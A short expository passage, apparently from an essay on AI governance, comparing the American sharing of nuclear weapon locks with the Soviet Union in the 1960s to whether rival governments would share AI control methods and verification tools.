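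In the 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. They wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Methods for keeping an AI system under control could be worth sharing for the same reason, but some of them also make the system more useful, and a government that expects to fight its rival may not want to improve the rival's weapons. Verification tools are easier to share, since both sides need to trust them before either will agree to slow its AI development.
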